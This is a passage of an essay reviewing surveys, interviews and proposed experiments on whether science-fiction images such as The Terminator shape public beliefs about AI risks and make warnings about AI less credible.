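The paper's abstract is misleading about these results. It says that people who thought AI was depicted realistically were more likely to see AIs as emotional partners or apocalyptic robots than to imagine them taking jobs or carrying out surveillance. But more than twice as many of them thought AI could replace jobs (54%) as thought it could take over the world (24%). They were more likely to believe in a takeover only when compared with people who found the media unrealistic.

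Even that difference, between 24% and 19%, could easily be due to chance. Nader and colleagues report that people who found the media realistic were 1.3 times more likely to think AI could take over the world, with a p-value of .005. Their counts do give an odds ratio of 1.3, (108 ÷ 347) ÷ (33 ÷ 142), but a standard chi-square test on the same counts gives a p-value of about .19. The larger gaps for jobs, surveillance and emotional relationships are statistically significant. On relationships, among people who took a side on both questions, 42% of those who found the media realistic thought they could have a relationship with an AI or feel affection for one, compared with 15% of those who found the media unrealistic.

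These figures give little support to the claim that films lead people to dismiss the danger of AI. People who find films unrealistic were about as likely as anyone else to think a takeover possible, and they were the most likely to think that AI could take jobs or spy on people. However, the question was about what AI can do, so someone could tick "take over the world" and still think it would never happen.

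Perceived realism could be a cause or a result of these beliefs. A viewer who trusts a film may come to believe that AI behaves as it does on screen. Someone who already expects a takeover, perhaps after reading Russell's book, may find a film about one more realistic. People who know little about AI might also be more likely both to find the films realistic and to expect a takeover. Nader and colleagues asked everything in one survey, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

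It isn't clear which films people had in mind. People who found the media realistic were more optimistic about AI's future (83% of those who took a side, against 64%), which would be odd if they had *The Terminator* in mind. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI came to mind, more people chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527).

Researchers could test whether perceived realism changes beliefs by showing everyone the same film and telling a random half that scientists had advised its makers. Some viewers of a climate film in Norwich said they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC, which gives some reason to expect an effect.

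In a study by Nader and colleagues, people who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. The researchers wrote that entertainment was "not as big of an influence" as we might suspect, but Scientific American cites the study as showing that entertainment "strongly shapes" perceptions of AI.

### Do people connect real dangers with the film?

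The best evidence is *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, none of them in science or engineering. Thirty of the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

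Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it. Many of them first thought of *The Terminator* when they imagined a bad future, and about a third of the 60 used a famous title as shorthand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of these brought it up anyway.

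Few of them expected these futures to happen, at least in that form. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and most thought it exaggerated real problems. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, then decided on reflection that things wouldn't turn out like that. This resembles L. J. Shrum's finding that television influences quick answers more than careful ones.

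Many of the students thought the worst scenarios could happen only in 100 or 200 years. Vicsek and Pinter call this temporal distancing. It may be the form of dismissal that matters most in practice, because a person can accept that machines might one day take over and still see no reason to support a law this year. But the interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have led the students to think of distant dates. They may also have thought a takeover was far away because the AI they knew seemed weak.

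The interviews suggest that people rely less on films to picture AI once they have used chatbots. In the first group, many students had never used advanced AI, and they often relied mainly on science fiction to imagine its future. The second group relied more on their own experience of ChatGPT and similar tools, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some of them thought real AI had shown how exaggerated the films were. Others wondered what might come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently. The two groups were made up of different students, and Vicsek and Pinter don't report how many in each relied on films.

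This may not apply to warnings. The researchers asked the students to invent a disaster, and films are an obvious source. Someone who reads that a scientist is worried about AI systems writing their own code already has a scenario, and may not think of a film.

Some warnings about AI may remind readers of films even without a picture of the Terminator. *Position* (2024), a paper that criticises unscientific claims about human-level AI, describes a common film plot in which humans look down on self-aware machines that want to survive, and the cleverer, stronger machines then threaten humanity. It argues that this image has spread to non-fiction, citing the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, which referred to "ever more powerful digital minds".

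### Do warnings become less credible?

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble science fiction plots. That is a reasonable inference from the interviews, but the interviewers didn't give people a warning and ask whether they believed it. No published experiment seems to have compared how credible people find the same warning with and without a reference to *The Terminator*. The experiment that showed people Skynet and Ultron beside a warning measured only support for AI. Kestin and Soares noted in March 2026 that even research on how people respond to arguments about AI and extinction is scarce.

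The closest survey evidence is *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans on the survey site Prolific whether they agreed with it, and why. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed into categories, and a comment could fall into more than one.

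| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people gave science fiction as a reason. One wrote that those who worry "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Allowing for chance, the share in a larger, similar sample would probably be at most about 5%. If films commonly made warnings sound silly, we would expect more people to say so.

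Only two people objected that AI has no body. This is some evidence against the idea that people who picture the Terminator find it hard to take danger from software seriously.

The 2.9% may be too low, because Rethink Priorities counted only comments that explicitly mentioned the idea. For example, one person who thought humans would always control AI also called the danger "catastrophic fairy tales". People also may not know why a warning seems far-fetched to them. A film could have made extinction seem unbelievable to some of the 23% who simply wrote that it wouldn't happen. Many of the 22% who said "not yet" sound like the Budapest students who put the danger a century or more away. Rethink Priorities didn't ask anyone about films, so it couldn't check whether film fans gave these reasons more often.

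The survey also looked only at people who disagreed with the statement. If *The Terminator* helped others imagine what extinction might involve, and so agree, these figures would not include them. In a separate Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, so most accepted a warning that might easily have reminded them of a film.

In a BBC *Reith Lectures* interview, Russell says that when he and his colleagues showed *Slaughterbots*, a film about autonomous weapons, to diplomats in Geneva, the Russian ambassador sneered that it was "just science fiction". This seems to support the claim that science fiction leads people to dismiss AI danger. But the film really was fiction, and a government that wants such weapons would have reason to dismiss any argument against them. The comparison might have been the ambassador's excuse for rejecting the warning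 rather than his reason.

Opponents can mention *The Terminator* to make a campaigner look foolish, as supporters of autonomous weapons did in Geneva in 2014. Vicsek and Pinter cite research by J. Kitzinger on what she calls the "sci-fi alibi", the habit of dismissing public concerns as fears learned from science fiction. She found that most people in her British research on biotechnology didn't treat films as a simple guide to what would happen. If she is right, officials who blame films for public concern may be underestimating the public.

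### Should people who warn about AI avoid the Terminator?

Russell's rule would be easy to test. Researchers could give people the same article about a scientist's warning, randomly assigning each person a version with a picture of a Terminator, a picture of a data centre or no picture, and then ask how believable the scientist was, how likely the danger was and how soon it might come. To have a good chance of detecting a small effect of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 4,700 people, less than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their experiments on AI headlines.

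A fourth group could read an article in which the scientist says that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*. Campaigners often say this, and it may help by correcting a mistaken picture of the danger, but it may also introduce that picture to people who didn't have it. The researchers should also ask how realistic people find the film, since a comparison could help with those who find it plausible and do harm with those who don't. If so, *Black Mirror* would be a safer comparison than *The Terminator* for an American audience, at least judging by the 2020 ratings.

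Until someone runs this experiment, the best reason to avoid the picture is that it gives a false idea of the danger, whether or not readers laugh at it. Readers of an article about Russell's cancer example have to imagine a machine that harms people while doing what they asked, and a picture of a robot with a gun doesn't help them do that.

The Future of Life Institute has also tried to replace the story. Its Worldbuilding Competition asks teams to imagine futures with friendly AI, and it helped set up a contest for television scripts about fair uses of the technology. The Budapest interviews show why it might want to, since students described bad futures in detail, while their good ones were mostly brief and close to the present, with smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and think it could hinder public debate about what people want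 from AI.

More hopeful stories might fill that gap, but nothing in the interviews suggests that they would make warnings more believable. A few students reacted against the films' gloom by becoming more positive about AI. An audience raised on stories about friendly machines could find a warning even harder to accept.
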